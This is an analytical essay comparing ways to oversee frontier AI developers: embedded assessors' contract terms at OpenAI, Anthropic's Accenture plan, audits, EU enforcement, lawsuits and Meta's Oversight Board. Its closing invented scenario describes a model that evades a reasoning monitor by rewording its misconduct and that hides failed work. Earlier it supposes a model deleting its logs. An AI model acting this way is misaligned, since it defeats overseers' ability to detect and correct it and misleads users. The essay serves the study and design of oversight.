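|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the two sides are still negotiating a wider study of monitoring |
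| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; about eight more in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

#### Contacts, messages and redactions

A researcher at OpenAI can message a colleague she has never met and ask about a strange result. Apollo's assessors may talk only to staff whom OpenAI selects, although they can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. But in descriptions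 quoted by thezvi, OpenAI promises both Apollo and Transluce access to researchers who can provide context.

Assessors also have trouble publishing what they hear in conversation. Apollo can use it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes the same thing independently. Suppose a researcher tells an assessor that a model has been deleting its logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the assessor can't find the logs herself, she can report that a refusal limited her conclusions, but not what the researcher said. This protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes, but a warning based mainly on someone's memory or judgement may never reach the public.

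OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a finding, but has agreed not to do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which would at least tell the public that something was missing. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency".

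Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce will publish those requests and say which ones OpenAI refused. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If OpenAI keeps its strongest models internal, as some of its staff have suggested, the public could learn the least about them.

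OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. This may be the most useful part of the agreement, since OpenAI's published policy gives its own employees no direct route to the committee.

#### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. The remaining dispute is whether the pilots are a first step or a retreat. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Mikita Balesni wrote that he had asked colleagues why the company was negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more, and that nobody had a good answer.

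OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to meet employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Some of OpenAI's caution is reasonable. Someone who can read its training code could do serious damage by leaking it, so it would be careless not to check that person's background. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let the company approve the investigators or have the final say on much of what they investigate. The objection to vetting would be stronger if OpenAI rejected an assessor for past criticism. Transluce's terms allow screening for security, confidentiality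 and conflicts of interest, and publishing the number of rejections and the reasons for them would make misuse of this screening easier to notice.

As thezvi points out, a more serious gap is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will study models and tests, and nobody will have the job of asking why staff let a test continue after an alert, which was one of the main questions in the Hugging Face case. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode considered the collaborations reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a start.

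The pilots are also short. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce plans about 14 weeks on site, including the follow-up. If a warning sign is equally likely to appear in any week of the year, there is about a 27% chance that Transluce will be there when it does. Its staff could find older signs, but only in records that OpenAI lets them read.

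Working so closely with a company can also weaken an assessor's independence. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Balesni helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI. No one has shown that either connection affected an assessment. People move between these organisations because few others have the skills. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which should help if the company applies them strictly.

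### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, for its embedded evaluation, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to lead the work (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 18 September 2026). The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys models, and talk directly to staff. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and could report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

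Anthropic's plan is much broader than what OpenAI signed, and it would fill the gap that thezvi identified. But Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled, including what evaluators should see, how they should report and how to fund them. OpenAI's plans also sounded broad in September, so a fair comparison will have to use the terms under which Accenture's people actually work.

Accenture's size could help it continue a project after an evaluator resigns, and it doesn't depend on one developer for most of its income. However, it earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it might not want to conclude that a popular model is unsafe. It may also have fewer people than METR or Apollo who would recognise a subtle sign of misalignment.

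Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published terms for embedded assessors of their own.

### Auditors, regulators and courts

An auditor usually checks a company's conduct against a standard. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier developers, and the companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 accepted an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company for ignoring it. It still seems to have had some effect, since ITPro reported that OpenAI cited it as one reason for its embedded assessments.

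An audit can only be as demanding as the standard it applies. Suppose an auditor examines the launch with the weak Portuguese filter. The launch complied if the company's framework requires a filter to block 95% of dangerous requests on average, but it broke the company's own rule if the framework requires 95% in every major language, and the auditor could prove this from the test results alone. Audits are therefore good for checking that a company ran a test or closed a gap it had promised to close, but poor at catching a danger that nobody thought of when writing the rules. The company also often pays the auditor, who may want to keep the contract.

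The EU's AI Office can act without a developer's invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which acts through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model through an API or source code, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. A scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by alerting the office to a possible systemic risk. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

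These powers are much stronger than an embedded assessor's, and they are publicly funded. But the office has to know what to ask for. If it requested "all records of unexpected agent behaviour", it would get either a huge volume of logs or an argument about definitions. The developer would find it very hard to evade a request for the alert of 27 June and the reply to it, but only someone inside would know to ask for them. The office also has to protect trade secrets, so the public might learn little of what it finds.

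A lawsuit can produce documents and sworn testimony, though slowly. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the state may learn who received the on-call staff's advice in June, but that could be a year or more after the decision.

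### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a rare example of a company giving an outside body power over some of its decisions. Users can appeal to the board about posts that Meta removed or left up on its social networks, and Meta can refer cases itself. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports that the board has issued more than 200 decisions. Its rulings to restore or remove a post bind Meta. The board has also made more than 300 non-binding recommendations about Meta's policies. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about three quarters of them at least partly.

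Yoshino and Lemos conclude that an AI developer's oversight body needs money that the company can't take back, and members with fixed terms whom nobody can remove without cause. They say it also needs standards that the company can't change when they become inconvenient. It should publish its reasoning, and the company should have to respond publicly even to nonbinding recommendations. They find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but far too opaque by these criteria. Its governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and few outsiders understand shareholders' powers to override the Trust.

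This assessment comes from people who belong to the institutional model they are judging, and a count of recommendations adopted "in whole or in part" can include many trivial changes. Still, an AI developer could easily copy the requirement to reply in public. If OpenAI had to publish a reasoned response to each of Apollo's recommendations, readers could judge the company's answers even where they couldn't see the evidence.

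The board's procedure would transfer less easily, because it relies on people seeing that Meta has deleted a post and complaining. The public can't appeal against a test it has never heard of, so an equivalent body for AI would need to take appeals from staff. It would also need to work fast, because someone may use a model to break into a hospital's computers in the weeks before the developer withdraws it. A similar delay in restoring a post only loses the author some readers.

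### Strengths and weaknesses compared

The table shows what each role can typically offer under current arrangements. Companies and countries differ, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators could turn out to have more access than OpenAI's.

| | Safety staff | Embedded assessor | Investigator after an incident | External auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to days | Days, while on site | Weeks after the harm | Follows a schedule | Often months |
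| Context | Deep, but often limited to one team | Good within the agreed scope | Good for one event | Mainly documents and controls | Whatever it knows to ask for |
| Independence | Weak; the company can dismiss them | Moderate; the company controls access | Moderate; the company may set the scope | Moderate; the company often pays | Strong |
| Authority | Mostly advice, though some can pause a test | Advice, sometimes with a route to directors | Usually none | Can report a broken rule | Can demand records and impose penalties |
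| Confidentiality | Can discuss secrets inside, rarely outside | Sees some secrets; the company can request redactions | Much the same as an embedded assessor | Sees records, usually publishes a summary | Can obtain secrets but has to protect them |
| Survival of staff turnover | Poor unless colleagues share what they know | Survives departures at the developer but ends with the contract | Leaves a written report | Keeps files from year to year | Lasts, but can lose its experts to industry |

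None of these roles offers both speed and independence. Safety staff can react in minutes because they work for the company, but that also means the company can dismiss them. Embedded assessment is meant to offer some of both, so its value depends heavily on details such as the list of approved contacts.

### Why each needs the other

Outsiders need someone inside the company to tell them where to look. Suppose an assessor has access to 1,300 transcripts but time to read only 100, and five contain evidence of a serious problem. If she picks at random, she has about a 33% chance of reading at least one of the five. If an engineer tells her that the trouble started after a change to one training task, she can narrow the search to 150 transcripts. If all five are among them, her chance rises above 99%. Without the engineer's help, tripling her reading time would raise it only to about 73%.

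Von Arx said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Korbak, the technical contact at OpenAI for the METR and Redwood inquiry, was one such employee. After his dismissal, the next person in that position may be slower to volunteer something the investigators didn't ask about.

Safety staff inside a developer need outsiders because the company can't fire someone else's employee. An outside assessor can raise a concern under her own name, so the employee who first raised it can stay anonymous, and she can repeat it after that employee has left. She can also tell an engineer that another company wrongly dismissed the same warning sign as harmless. If she stays for months, she may earn the kind of trust that an insider-partial mediator has, but by then she may be less willing to embarrass people she has come to know. The developer can still decline to renew her contract, so she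 isn't completely protected either.

SB 53 probably doesn't protect reports made only to an embedded assessor, so an employee in California who wants the law's protection should also report to a recipient it recognises.

Aviation has long combined inside expertise with outside investigation. When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, it brings in technical staff from the airline and the manufacturer because they know the aircraft best. But the board leads the inquiry, can subpoena evidence and determines the probable cause without them. The companies don't choose the dates of the inquiry. An AI developer could agree to a similar arrangement before its next incident, when it doesn't yet know which facts it would want to leave out.

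### A monitor that goes quiet

Suppose a developer uses an automated monitor to read a new model's reasoning during internal use. The monitor normally flags about ten suspicious transcripts a week. An engineer notices that it has flagged none for two weeks. If flags arrive independently at the usual rate, the chance of this is

e^(−20) ≈ 0.000000002,

or about two in a billion. So something has changed. The model may be behaving better, the monitor may have broken, or the model may have learned to describe the same misconduct in words that the monitor lets through. In this invented case it is the last of these. The company plans to release the model in 30 days.

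#### Inside only

The engineer tells her manager about the missing flags on day 1. He is pleased, because the team changed the training three weeks earlier to reduce misbehaviour, and the change seems to have worked. On day 6 the people who run the monitor confirm that the software is working. She still thinks someone should read a sample of transcripts by hand, and on day 14 she gets ten minutes with the company's safety committee. The leader of the training team presents the missing flags as evidence that the new training worked. Nobody orders a review of the transcripts, and the model launches on day 30.

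The company had the warning sign on the first day, along with the context it needed. It lost the warning because everyone who could interpret the silence had a reason to welcome it. If the engineer resigns in the meantime, nobody left will find the silence odd.

#### Outside only

The engineer says nothing, and the company relies on assessors who receive the model through an API on day 20. They run their own tests for a week, and the model passes. Nobody has told them that the monitor used to flag ten transcripts a week, so they don't know that anything needs explaining. An auditor would later confirm that the monitor ran every day, as the company's framework requires.

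On day 75 a customer discovers that the model has been hiding failed work. A regulator requests the monitoring records on day 80, receives them on day 110 and finds the sudden drop. The outsiders are independent and the regulator has real power, but they take more than 100 days to discover what the engineer knew on the first day.

#### Combined

The engineer tells both her manager and an embedded assessor on day 1. On day 3 the assessor reruns the monitor on 50 old transcripts it had flagged, and it flags 48 again. The software works, so the assessor asks for 200 recent transcripts and has two colleagues read them without the monitor. By day 8 they have found the same kind of misconduct in six of the recent transcripts, described in more innocent terms.

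The manager can now look at six examples instead of arguing about what an absence means. The assessor also sends the examples to the board committee that can delay a release, and the directors delay it on day 10. The engineer knew that ten flags a week was normal, and the assessor provided readers with no stake in the training change.

This arrangement fails easily. If the engineer isn't an approved contact, the assessor has to involve the company before they can talk properly, which might take three days and would reveal who raised the concern. If the assessor's agreement covers only the company's tests, the company could refuse her the transcripts from internal use. If her six weeks ended last Friday, the engineer again has only ten minutes with the committee. If the company responds by keeping the model internal, terms like Transluce's would stop the assessor from publishing the finding.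 Another developer whose monitor had just stopped raising alerts might then take the lack of alerts as good news.
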